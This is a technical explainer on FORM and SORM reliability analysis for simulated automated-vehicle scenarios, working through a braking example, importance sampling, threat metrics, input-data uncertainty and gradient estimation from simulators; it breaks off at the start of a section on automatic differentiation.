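# First- and second-order reliability analysis of automated vehicles and neural controllers

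## How a driving scenario becomes a failure probability

First- and second-order reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how often a system fails when failures are too rare to count. It comes from structural engineering, where the system is a bridge or a frame, the uncertain inputs are loads and material strengths, and the failure probabilities of interest range from roughly one in a hundred to one in a hundred million. An analyst finds the most likely combination of inputs that would break the structure, approximates the edge of the failure region near that combination with a simple surface, and uses a formula to calculate the probability that the inputs fall beyond it. According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), the mathematical theory was complete by the end of the 1980s, and modern design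 codes are still based on it.

A few studies, most from 2019 to 2024, applied the idea to automated vehicles in simulation and to controllers or predictors that contain neural networks. The inputs become speeds, gaps, reaction times and sensor disturbances, and a driving simulator replaces the structural model. The mathematics stays the same, and a single braking manoeuvre shows how it works.

### From a traffic situation to a number

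Developers of driver assistance systems used to prove safety by driving many test kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, considered this too expensive for higher levels of automation. They proposed deliberately varying traffic situations and describing each at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario replaces the sentence with parameters and their ranges, such as lane width, curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and it is the only one of the three that can be run.

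In their definition, a logical scenario can optionally include probability distributions and correlations for its parameters. Reliability analysis requires the distributions, because without them there is no probability to estimate. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) defines a logical scenario as a map from a parameter space to concrete scenarios for a fixed set of *deterministic* models, so the same inputs must always produce the same run. If the simulator adds random noise, that noise has to become one of the inputs, because otherwise failure is not a function of the inputs.

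The braking example is a logical scenario with two parameters. On a dry road, a car closes on a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Once it reacts it brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. Two quantities differ from one encounter to the next, independently of each other:

- the gap to the obstacle when it comes into view, which follows a normal distribution with mean 60 m and standard deviation 5 m;
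- the reaction time, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 s and standard deviation 0.1 s.

These two distributions together are the input distribution. What remains is a rule that separates good runs from bad ones. Reliability engineers use a limit-state function, usually written g: a number computed from one run that is positive when the run is safe and zero or negative when it fails. Here it is the distance left over after the car has stopped:

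g = gap − 20 × reaction time − 25

In an average encounter the gap is 60 m, and the car covers 10 m while it reacts and 25 m while it brakes, so g is 60 − 10 − 25 = 25 m. With a gap of 40 m and a reaction time of 0.8 s, g is −1 m and the car hits the obstacle. The failure probability p is the probability that g ≤ 0 when gap and reaction time follow their distributions. It equals the integral of the input density over the failure region, the set of inputs with g ≤ 0. For a real simulator nobody can write down this region in advance, so the only way to learn whether a point belongs to it is to run the simulation there.

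The result is a probability per encounter, not per kilometre or per hour. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario as the basic metric. It uses the law of total probability to write this as a sum over all logical scenarios, where each term is the probability that the scenario occurs times the probability that it then ends in failure. Everything below concerns the probability of failure within a logical scenario, taking one such scenario at a time.

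### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate p is crude Monte Carlo: draw gaps and reaction times from their real distributions, run each pair, and report the share of runs that fail. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, whatever shape the failure region has. It also comes with its own error bar. Each run either fails or does not, so the variance of the estimated share after N runs is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error:

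relative error = √[(1 − p) / (N p)]

Setting this to 10% and solving for N gives N = 100(1 − p)/p, or about 100/p when p is small. A 10% error therefore requires about a hundred observed failures, however rare they are. In the user manual for UQ[py]Lab, ETH Zurich's uncertainty analysis software, Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret (2024) give the standard example of a one-in-a-thousand probability, which requires 100,000 runs.

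For the braking car, p is about 1.7 in a million, so estimating it takes about 58 million runs. At one second per run, that is nearly two years of computing. A million runs would produce 1.7 crashes on average and would have about an 18% chance of producing none. In *Structural Reliability Methods*, a standard textbook, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) reject this way of sampling for small probabilities because nearly every run returns a zero. They recommend sampling mostly where failures occur, which requires finding those regions first.

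### The likeliest crash

Gap and reaction time have different units and different spreads, so "close to normal driving" has no obvious meaning in metres and seconds. The remedy is to rewrite the inputs as independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The space of these new variables is called standard normal space. For a normal input the rewriting amounts to subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

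u₁ = (gap − 60) / 5, u₂ = (reaction time − 0.5) / 0.1

The formula u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)) converts an independent input x with continuous cumulative distribution function F into a standard normal variable u, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It preserves percentiles, so the 99th percentile of x maps to the 99th percentile of u. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) gives this mapping. Dependent inputs need a more elaborate transformation, typically the Rosenblatt or Nataf transformation.

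In the new variables the limit-state function of the braking car becomes

G(u) = 25 + 5u₁ − 2u₂

and the boundary between safe and failing runs, G = 0, is a straight line. The average encounter sits at the origin. Probability density in this space depends only on the distance from the origin and falls off as exp(−distance²/2), the same in every direction. It follows, as Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, point out, that the failing point closest to the origin is also the failing point with the highest density. That point is the design point, or most probable failure point. Its distance from the origin is the reliability index, beta (β).

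For a straight line the design point is the foot of the perpendicular from the origin. Here that is u₁ = −4.31 and u₂ = 1.72, which translates back to a gap of about 38.5 m and a reaction time of about 0.67 s. The likeliest crash combines a very short gap with a moderately slow reaction. Other routes to a crash are longer. With an average reaction the gap would have to shrink to 35 m, which is 5 standard deviations out and has a density 5.6 times lower. With an average gap the reaction would have to take 1.75 s, which is 12.5 standard deviations out and can be forgotten. The distance to the design point is

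β = 25 / √(5² + 2²) ≈ 4.64

Engineers also use the direction of the design point to judge how much each variable matters. The squared components of the unit vector pointing towards it add up to 1 and serve as importance factors. Here the gap accounts for 86% and the reaction time for 14%.

When g comes from a simulator, nobody can drop a perpendicular by inspection, and an algorithm has to search. The classic one, which Rackwitz and Fiessler published in 1978, usually starts at the origin. It replaces G by its tangent at the current point, moves to the nearest point on the boundary of that tangent approximation, and repeats:

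new u = [(∇G · u − G(u)) / |∇G|²] × ∇G

Here ∇G is the gradient, the list of slopes of G with respect to each input. Driving simulators do not automatically provide it. For the braking car, the first step reaches the design point because G is linear. In general, the search stops when β and the point are stable to about three decimal places. Ditlevsen and Madsen warn that the sequence need not converge, and if it does, the result may be closest to the origin only among nearby points on the failure boundary.

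Early reliability indices took a linear approximation of g at the average inputs and divided its mean by its standard deviation. But this index depends on how g is written. For example, g and g³ are zero in the same places and describe the same failures, yet the index for g³ is a third of the index for g. In 1974, Hasofer and Lind proposed using the distance to the boundary instead, which stays the same when the formula for that boundary is rewritten.

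The step from β to a probability is the first-order reliability method, FORM. It replaces the failure boundary by a flat surface touching it at the design point. Because standard normal space looks the same in all directions, the axes can be turned until one of them passes through the design point. Being beyond the flat surface then means that a single standard normal variable exceeds β, whatever the other inputs do. Hence

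p ≈ Φ(−β)

For the braking car, Φ(−4.64) is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.7 in a million. The formula is exact here because the boundary is a straight line, as FORM assumes. A direct calculation gives the same result. Because g is a sum of independent normal variables, it is also normal, with mean 25 m and standard deviation √29 ≈ 5.39 m, so the probability that it is zero or below is Φ(−25/5.39). FORM needed one evaluation of g and one gradient, plus perhaps a second evaluation to check that the point found lies on the boundary, compared with 58 million runs.

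### When the boundary bends

The boundary in standard normal space is flat only in special cases. If the car's speed also varies, the boundary curves, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and reaction distance becomes a product of two random inputs. Non-normal inputs also curve the boundary, because the percentile mapping stretches the space unevenly.

The second-order reliability method, SORM, measures the curvature of the boundary at the design point and corrects the FORM number for it. With n inputs the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures there, κ₁ to κₙ₋₁. Karl Breitung's formula multiplies the FORM estimate by one factor for each:

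p ≈ Φ(−β) × (1 + βκ₁)^(−1/2) × … × (1 + βκₙ₋₁)^(−1/2)

In this convention, which Marelli and colleagues use, positive curvature means the boundary bends away from the origin. The flat surface then makes the failure region too large, and the correction lowers the estimate. Ditlevsen and Madsen give curvature the opposite sign and would write 1 − βκ, so anyone comparing figures from different sources has to check which convention each one uses.

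For β = 4 and a single curved direction with κ = 0.25, FORM gives Φ(−4) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung's formula multiplies this by (1 + 4 × 0.25)^(−1/2) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 to give 2.24 × 10⁻⁵, so FORM's estimate was about two fifths too high. Numerical integration over a parabola with the same curvature gives 2.20 × 10⁻⁵. A refinement by Hohenbichler and colleagues, which replaces β inside the factors with φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density, gives 2.21 × 10⁻⁵.

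FORM's error is larger when the boundary curves in the other direction. With κ = −0.2 the boundary wraps partly around the origin, and the same β of 4 gives a failure probability of 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than double the FORM value. At κ = −0.25 the formula breaks down and returns infinity. Near the design point, this boundary follows a circle of radius 4 around the origin, so a whole arc of failing points is almost equally likely and no single point can represent them.

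The size of the curvature correction depends on the system. If the speed in the braking example follows a normal distribution with mean 20 m/s and standard deviation 1 m/s, beta drops from 4.64 to 3.97 and the FORM estimate rises about twentyfold, to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung's correction for curvature then adds less than 2%. Ditlevsen and Madsen report something similar for structures, where the boundary for an individual failure mode is often almost flat. A nearly flat boundary can't be assumed for a vehicle whose software switches between braking, steering and doing nothing, because each switch can put a kink or a jump into g, and curvature is not defined at a kink.

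SORM also requires more computation because it needs second derivatives of G at the design point, and their number grows with the square of the number of inputs. Breitung proved in 1984 that SORM's relative error approaches zero as the boundary moves out to infinity, but the theorem does not bound the error for a boundary at a finite distance.

### Sampling around the design point

There is a way to keep the design point and drop the assumption about shape. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that fails more often than the real one and weights each run to correct for the change. A convenient choice, which *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) credits to the reliability engineer Robert Melchers, is the standard normal density moved so that its centre is the design point. Write d for the design point and u₁,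 …, u_N for N draws, each now a whole set of inputs. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × exp(β²/2) × Σ I(uₖ) × exp(−uₖ · d)

where I(uₖ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it is safe. The two exponentials together are the weight of a run, the real density at that point divided by the density that produced the draw. For the braking car, the draws now scatter around a gap of 38.5 m and a reaction time of 0.67 s. About half of them crash. A crash exactly at the design point counts for exp(−β²/2), or 0.00002, because the new distribution produces such inputs some 48,000 times as often as the real one. Crashes farther beyond the boundary count for less.

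When the boundary is flat, the variance of this estimator has a closed form. For β = 4.64, it implies that a 10% relative error requires about 530 runs, compared with 58 million for crude Monte Carlo. The 530 runs don't include the search for the design point.

The estimator does not assume that the failure boundary is flat. The expected value of one term is the integral of I × (real density / sampling density) × sampling density. The sampling density cancels, leaving the integral of the real density over the true failure region, which is p. The boundary affects the estimate only through I, which the simulator determines for every draw. If the boundary curves, the simulator classes some draws differently than a flat approximation would, and the average shifts accordingly. In the example with β = 4 and κ = 0.25, the estimate settles near 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ without any calculation of curvature. A badly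 placed centre makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, and Marelli and colleagues note that even a search that has not fully converged can give much better results than crude Monte Carlo.

*Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) gives the one formal condition, which is that the sampling density must be positive wherever failures can occur. A normal density is positive everywhere, so the condition always holds here, but a finite sample can still miss part of the failure region. Suppose the region has a second, equally likely part on the opposite side of the origin, with its own design point, also at β = 4. That part lies eight standard deviations from the centre of the draws, too far for any practical sample to reach. The estimate will be half the true probability, yet its standard error will look acceptable. The estimator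 is unbiased only on average over endlessly many repetitions, and almost all of the missing half comes from repetitions too rare to see in practice.

Many studies replace the simulator with a surrogate, a fitted model that imitates it and takes less computation to run. Sampling the surrogate gives an unbiased estimate of how often it fails, so any difference between its failure rate and the simulator's becomes an error in the estimated failure probability.

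A FORM or SORM probability is calculated from a formula in β and the curvatures, so more simulator runs do not improve it once the search for the design point has converged. It also has no error bar. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) notes that both methods idealise the failure surface and provide no measure of the resulting error. Ditlevsen and Madsen accordingly treat Monte Carlo simulation, though slow, as the decisive check on them. A sampling estimate that starts from the same design point uses FORM only to choose where to centre its draws. It is still a Monte Carlo estimate, with a standard error that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Its agreement with brute-force Monte Carlo is good evidence that the sampling and the search for the centre worked, but no evidence that Φ(−β) was close to the true failure probability.

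## How the failure measure and the input data shape the estimate

The braking-car example had a convenient limit-state function, the distance left after stopping, and its two input distributions were given. For a real simulator, the analyst has to choose the failure measure and the input distributions. The failure measure determines whether a search can find the design point, and the distributions strongly affect the estimated probability.

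### A crash label has no slope

Crude Monte Carlo works with a simulator that outputs only 1 for a safe run and 0 for a crash, but a gradient search does not. The search starts at the average encounter, where a slightly shorter gap or a slightly slower reaction still gives 1, so every slope is zero. The Rackwitz–Fiessler update is then undefined because it divides by the squared length of the gradient. The output also has no slope at the failure boundary, where it jumps between 1 and 0.

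A graded measure has to change continuously with the inputs, so that its slope at one point can be used to estimate nearby values. No measure can meet this requirement for an input that takes only discrete values, such as vehicle type. The measure also has to keep changing far from failure, because the average encounter may be four or five standard deviations from a crash. It must reach its limit exactly where failure begins, or the method will calculate the probability of a different event.

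Three measures are common in driving studies:

- **Minimum distance** is the smallest gap between the two vehicles during a run.
- **Time-to-collision (TTC)** is the time until they would touch if both kept their present speeds, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Analysts usually take the smallest value in the run.
- **Brake threat number (BTN)** is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the deceleration the car can achieve. At 0 there is no threat, and above 1 braking can no longer prevent the crash.

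In the braking example, all three depend only on g, the distance to spare. When the car has slowed to speed v, the obstacle is g + v²/16 metres away. The minimum distance is therefore g itself. TTC is g/v + v/16, and its smallest value is √g/2 for g between 0 and 25 m. BTN in a safe run peaks when the brakes come on, at 25/(g + 25). All three reach their limits at g = 0, so they describe the same failures and give the same β of 4.64. The search for that β still depends on which one the analyst picks:

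| Limit-state function | Value in the average encounter | Where the first search step lands |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance = g | 25 m | On the boundary |
| Minimum TTC = √g/2 | 2.5 s | g = −25 m |
| 1 − BTN = g/(g + 25) | 0.5 | g = −25 m |
| 1/BTN − 1 = g/25 | 1 | On the boundary |

At g = −25 m, the car hits the obstacle at full speed just as the brakes come on. Minimum TTC is zero there, as it is in every collision, so the search has no slope to follow back. BTN is infinite there. An algorithm that shortens overshooting steps could recover, and rewriting BTN as 1/BTN − 1 avoids the problem because the function is then linear in g.

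Where the limit is set matters even more. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) applies three pass/fail criteria to the same simulations. For the braking car, the probability of failing is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ when the criterion is no collision, 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ when it is TTC above 1 s, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ when it is BTN below 0.8. An analyst who used the BTN criterion as a stand-in for crashes would overestimate their probability by a factor of about 145, even with a perfect search.

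### Near misses, non-events and severe crashes

These measures work less well in real traffic than with a stationary obstacle. When a car follows another at a distance of 1 m and exactly the same speed, TTC is infinite and BTN is 0, and both would be the same at half a metre. Minimum distance reflects the danger but ignores speed. It ranks a car that stops normally 2 m behind a queue as closer to failure than one that brakes hard from motorway speed and stops with 3 m to spare, so it may steer a search towards dense traffic instead of crashes.

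Åsljung's doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022), defines time to collision (TTC) with constant acceleration instead of constant speed. With this definition, a small change in braking can make TTC jump. For example, with a gap of 20 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s and a relative deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the predicted collision is 4 s away. With slightly harder braking, the vehicles never meet and TTC jumps from 4 s to infinity.

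The way a program computes a measure can also remove its slope. In *Using Time-to-React based on Naturalistic Traffic Object Behavior for Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues prefer to measure the time left in which steering, braking or accelerating could still avoid the collision. Their program finds this time by stepping through time and testing each manoeuvre. The result changes only in whole time steps, so a tiny change in an input usually has no effect on it. The result also has a kink wherever the best evasive manoeuvre changes.

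Many runs contain no conflict. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane ahead, and *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* evaluates TTC and BTN only when the two vehicles overlap sideways. If the other vehicle stays in its own lane, neither measure is evaluated. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) obtained a meaningful BTN in only about 6% of their initial cut-in runs. If the average cut-in, where a gradient search starts, is among the other 94%, the search has no slope to follow. An extra term for how close a run came to producing a conflict would supply one, but they warn that merged metrics can pull a search in conflicting directions.

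Severity poses the opposite problem, because the measure has to keep changing after contact. Minimum distance and minimum TTC are zero in every crash, however severe, and BTN goes to infinity in every crash if it is computed up to impact. Impact speed does vary with severity, and for the braking car it equals 4√(−g). It is 4 m/s in a crash that 1 m more room would have prevented and 8 m/s in one that needed 4 m more. If only impacts above 8 m/s count as failures, β rises to 5.39 and the failure probability falls to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, almost 50 times lower than the probability of any collision.

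*Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Kristiansson, 2022) keeps two scales, minimum TTC for runs without a crash and impact speed for crashes. Gyllenhammar and colleagues use a single scale, BTN capped at 1 plus the impact speed. That suits a method that only ranks runs, but a gradient search would meet a sharp corner at the moment of contact, because the impact speed, 4√(−g), starts with an infinite slope. Squaring the impact speed avoids the corner in this example. The square divided by −16 equals g, so it continues the minimum distance smoothly into the failure region.

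### How threat metrics performed as guides

Åsljung's thesis directly compares such measures, which he calls threat metrics, as guides for subset simulation. This method draws a first batch of runs from the real input distribution, ranks them by the metric and keeps a fixed share closest to failure, often a tenth. It generates new runs by making small random changes to the inputs of the kept runs, rejecting changes that leave the selected region. It repeats the selection until enough runs fail, then multiplies the shares to estimate the failure probability. Four selections of a tenth, followed by a batch in which 30% of runs fail, give 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

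In *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation*, Åsljung, Zandén and colleagues (2021) tested an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking in a simulated cut-in. All the metrics they tried gave failure rates relatively close to a Monte Carlo reference, and metrics tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, such as BTN, did a little better. The thesis abstract calls the differences in precision significant, though its conclusions describe the choice of metric as less critical for subset simulation than for the thesis's second method, extreme value theory.

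Extreme value theory fits a distribution to the most threatening moments in recorded driving and extrapolates it to collisions. On data from human drivers, the type of metric clearly changed the estimated collision frequency, and the metric tied to unavoidable collisions looked much more credible. Åsljung suggests that this result differs from the one for subset simulation because subset simulation uses only the order of the runs, whereas extrapolation uses the metric's values.

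A gradient search also uses the metric's values, so the mild differences between metrics under subset simulation are little evidence that the choice matters little here. In the braking example, minimum distance, TTC and BTN rank the safe runs in almost the same order, so subset simulation would select much the same runs with any of them. The first gradient step, however, lands either on the boundary or far beyond it, depending on the metric. BTN's advantage in extrapolation doesn't automatically transfer to gradient search either, because extrapolation requires a well-behaved tail and gradient search requires well-behaved slopes, and a metric can have one without the other.

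Åsljung advises choosing a metric that gives a non-zero value to every run with potential for failure, because subset simulation may otherwise miss critical scenarios. A gradient search needs such a metric even more, since it follows one path instead of a population of runs. He also found that BTN was very conservative in the simulated cut-ins when it was calculated by assuming constant acceleration. A version calculated afterwards from the vehicles' actual motion counted a quarter as many failures. FORM would inherit this discrepancy if applied to the predictive version, because the two versions put the failure boundary in different places.

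### What the input distributions contribute

Even with a perfect failure measure, the estimated failure probability depends heavily on the inputs. If the standard deviation of the gap in the braking example is 6 m instead of 5 m, β drops from 4.64 to 3.95 and the failure probability rises about 22-fold, to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, with no change to the car. Shortening the average gap by 1 m multiplies the probability by only 2.4.

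Recorded traffic rarely gives a precise enough estimate of the spread in the gap. From 300 encounters, an analyst could estimate a standard deviation of 5 m with a standard error of about 0.2 m. Varying the standard deviation by one standard error either way gives failure probabilities from 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, almost a fivefold range. By comparison, importance sampling can easily reduce the sampling error to 10%. The fivefold range also depends on the gap being normally distributed. The design point lies at a gap of 38.5 m, and 300 recordings would almost certainly contain no gap that short, so the data could not confirm the shape of the distribution near that point.

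de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, measured this effect with real driving data. Twenty drivers had each driven a 50 km route six times in one instrumented car, producing 63 hours of recordings. The researchers fitted a distribution to each type of scenario by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded case and adds them up. They then simulated a simple adaptive cruise control and estimated its crash probability by importance sampling, with 10,000 runs per scenario type after an initial 10,000 to find critical cases.

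To see how the limited data affected the estimate, they used bootstrapping. A thousand times, they drew a new set of the same size from the recorded cases, with repeats allowed, refitted the distribution and recalculated the crash probability. This required no new simulations because they could reweight the existing runs to match each new distribution.

| Scenario | Recorded cases | Crash probability | Standard deviation due to limited data | Standard deviation due to limited simulation |
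|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead decelerates | 1,300 | 0.732% | 0.152% | 0.013% |
| Cut-in | 297 | 0.188% | 0.138% | 0.009% |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 291 | 0.920% | 0.505% | 0.013% |

The uncertainty from the data was 11 to 38 times the uncertainty from the simulations, so running more simulations would barely have reduced the total uncertainty. For cut-ins, the uncertainty from the data was nearly three quarters of the estimate.

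A single recording could change the result. Shortly before hour 37, the car was travelling at 27.9 m/s as it approached a vehicle moving at 11.5 m/s, and adding this case visibly raised the estimated risk for its scenario type. The estimates also tended to fall as more data came in. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that this is because the fitting method uses wider bell curves when there are fewer cases, which fattens the tails, where most crashes occur.

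The controller in the 2023 paper crashed far more often than any acceptable product would, and the paper expects a safer system to need much more data. The paper also distinguishes its method from a measure of data completeness that de Gelder and colleagues proposed in 2019, which compared the whole fitted distribution with the unknown true one. The 2023 method considers only the region where the system crashes, so how much data is enough depends on the system under test.

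Analysts rely on judgement where recorded data are lacking. Sharp (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Complex Vehicle Scenarios with Subset Simulation*, combined driving data with expert assumptions to build the input distributions for two complex scenarios. The quality of those assumptions limited the results. Sharp used the failing samples to calculate how much each parameter mattered, and so identify which distributions most needed refinement. The importance factors from a FORM analysis can serve the same purpose. In the braking example, they imply that the analyst should collect more data on gaps before collecting more on reaction times.

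*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW dealt with limited data when validating its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. The framework separates natural variability, such as whether a pedestrian steps out, from lack of knowledge, such as how often a sensor misses one, and includes both in the risk estimate. In one example, a sensor that missed none of 1,000 pedestrians is given a failure probability of 1 in 1,002 instead of zero. For the braking car, the same principle means averaging the failure probability over the plausible standard deviations of the gap. With 300 recordings, this raises the estimated probability by roughly 30%.

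More data may not help if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Its illustrative log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show only four failures. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative. Their analysis concerns the reliability of the monitor, not the distribution of traffic scenarios, but the same problem arises when a driving simulation needs the rate of missed detections, because that rate cannot be calculated from a log that counts them together with false alarms.

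## How gradients are obtained from simulators and neural controllers

The failure measure of the braking car is a formula, so an analyst can derive its gradient by hand. A driving simulator returns only the measure's value, but the usual search for the design point needs both the value and the gradient at every step. The analyst can estimate the gradient from extra simulator runs, compute it from a fitted model, or differentiate through the simulator and the controller inside it.

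### What one search step needs

The Rackwitz–Fiessler search described earlier is known as HL-RF, after Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler. Each step uses the value of the limit-state function g and its gradient at one point, with the gradient expressed in standard normal units. If g rises by 1 m per metre of gap, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 m, the slope is 5 m per unit of u₁, the standard normal variable for the gap. For a non-normal input, the conversion factor changes from point to point.

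In the version of the braking example where speed also varies, with mean 20 m/s and standard deviation 1 m/s, the search goes like this:

| Step | Gap | Reaction time | Speed | G | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 m | 0.50 s | 20.0 m/s | 25 m | 0 |
| 1 | 43.6 m | 0.63 s | 22.0 m/s | −0.50 m | 4.06 |
| 2 | 44.5 m | 0.64 s | 22.1 m/s | −0.001 m | 3.97 |
| 3 | 44.6 m | 0.64 s | 22.1 m/s | 0.000 m | 3.97 |

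A fourth step moves the point by less than 0.001, which is the default tolerance in UQpy, an open-source Python package for uncertainty analysis. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 2.7 million runs to estimate the same probability with a 10% error.

The search does not always converge. According to the Ansys documentation *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)*, the method requires a limit-state function that is continuous and sufficiently smooth in standard normal space, and a unique design point. In *An Iterative Two-step Lagrangian-based Method for Evaluation of Structural Reliability Index*, Roudak, Karamloo and Shayanfar (2022) tried HL-RF on nine difficult test functions, and it failed to converge on any of them. On one function, the search went back and forth between two points because the gradient at each sent it to the other. Their own algorithm converged on all nine, in 61 to 71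 iterations. It makes two moves per iteration, which are more cautious than HL-RF's, and each needs a gradient. With 12 inputs and gradients computed from extra runs, 70 iterations would take about 1,800 runs.

### One extra run per input

Finite differences need no access to the simulator's code. The analyst changes one input by a small amount h, runs the simulator again and divides the change in G by h:

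∂G/∂uᵢ ≈ [G(u + h eᵢ) − G(u)] / h

Here eᵢ is the unit vector along input i. With 12 inputs, one gradient takes 13 runs, one at the current point and one for each input. A search of ten steps therefore takes 130 runs. Changing each input in both directions is more accurate but takes 25 runs per gradient. UQpy uses finite differences with h = 0.01 by default, while the Technical University of Munich's reliability code, *First-Order Reliability Method*, requires users to supply a gradient function.

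In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), driving scenarios in CARLA, an open-source simulator, took about 13 minutes each on average. At that rate, a gradient for 12 inputs that needs 13 runs takes nearly three hours, unless the runs are done in parallel.

A larger difficulty is choosing h. Suppose the simulated car in the braking example can begin to brake only at ticks 0.05 s apart. The default h of 0.01 lengthens the reaction time by 0.001 s. In 49 cases out of 50, the car still brakes at the same tick, and the estimated slope is zero. In the remaining case, it brakes one tick later and travels another metre, so the estimated slope is −100 m per standard deviation, while the true slope is −2. The estimates average to the true slope, but a search that uses only one of them goes badly wrong. With h = 1, the reaction time changes by exactly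 two ticks and the estimate is right.

Simulator noise has a similar effect. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeated identical scenarios in CARLA and measured how far the paths of vehicles and pedestrians differed. Under some conditions the deviation from the mean reached 59 cm. CARLA achieved the 1 cm they considered acceptable only when the computer's load stayed at or below 75% and the run ended at the first collision. Among newer papers, *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* notes that pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even with a fixed seed, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes significant non-determinism in common simulators.

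If each value of G can be wrong by up to ε, and the second derivative of G is at most L in size, the error in the slope is at most

L h / 2 + 2ε / h

The first term comes from the curvature of G and grows with h, while the second comes from the noise and shrinks with h. The bound is smallest at h = 2√(ε/L), where it equals 2√(εL). *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) also chooses h from the noise level and the curvature, but must estimate the curvature from additional evaluations. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) instead searches for a suitable h by bisection, because the derivative in the formula is often hard to estimate.

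For speed in the braking example, L is 0.125 and the slope at the start is −3. With an error of 1 cm in G, the best h is 0.57 and the slope error is at most 2.4%. With an error of 59 cm in G, the best h is 4.3, which is longer than the distance to the design point, and the slope error can be up to 18%.

Chance and colleagues trace this kind of noise to causes such as thread scheduling and parallel processing, which change the order of calculations from run to run. Rounding errors alone would repeat exactly on the same hardware with the same program and order of execution. Reliability analysis can usually treat randomness as an input, but it cannot do so here. An analyst can fix a random seed but has no distribution for the order in which an operating system schedules its threads.

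### Slopes from a fitted model

A surrogate fitted to a few hundred or thousand runs has a known formula, so computing its gradients takes very little computation. In a sense, FORM is already a surrogate method. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) describes it as a linear model of the limit-state function, built at the design point. Daimler and Dynardo also used a surrogate for the traffic-jam scenario in the next section.

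Differentiating a surrogate gives the surrogate's exact gradient, which can be far from the true gradient even when the surrogate's values are accurate. If a surrogate of the braking car is never more than 10 cm off, but its error ripples with a wavelength of one standard deviation, its slope can be off by 0.63 m per standard deviation, almost a third of the true slope for reaction time. One of Roudak and colleagues' test functions contains a similar ripple. The ripple changes the function's value by at most 0.006, compared with a value of about 270 at the average inputs, but it changes the slopes by up to 0.1, and two of the main slopes are only 1. On this function, HL-RF had not converged after 400 iterations.

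The surrogate usually fits worst near the design point, where it has to extrapolate because runs drawn from the real input distribution cluster around the average encounter and contain few failures. For this reason, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) reject using surrogates of the whole system to generate rare events in *RADIUM*, which presents a framework for finding and repairing robot failures. Refitting the surrogate with new runs near the points that the search finds reduces the problem. One simulator run at the final point then shows whether it lies on the real failure boundary, though another part of that boundary could still be closer.

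A surrogate is safer when it only guides the sampling. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) tested neural networks that drove a simulated racing car from images. The simulator included a rendering engine and did not easily provide gradients, so they fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical interpolation, to the latest 1,000 runs and took gradients from it. They refitted it after every 8,000 runs. They still used the simulator to determine which runs failed. An inaccurate gradient therefore wastes runs, whereas in a FORM search on a surrogate it moves the design point and changes the result.

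### Multiplying derivatives over time

If the simulator and the controller are both differentiable programs, software can compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in them. Its reverse mode works backwards from the result and computes the derivatives with respect to all inputs in a single pass. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, is this reverse mode.

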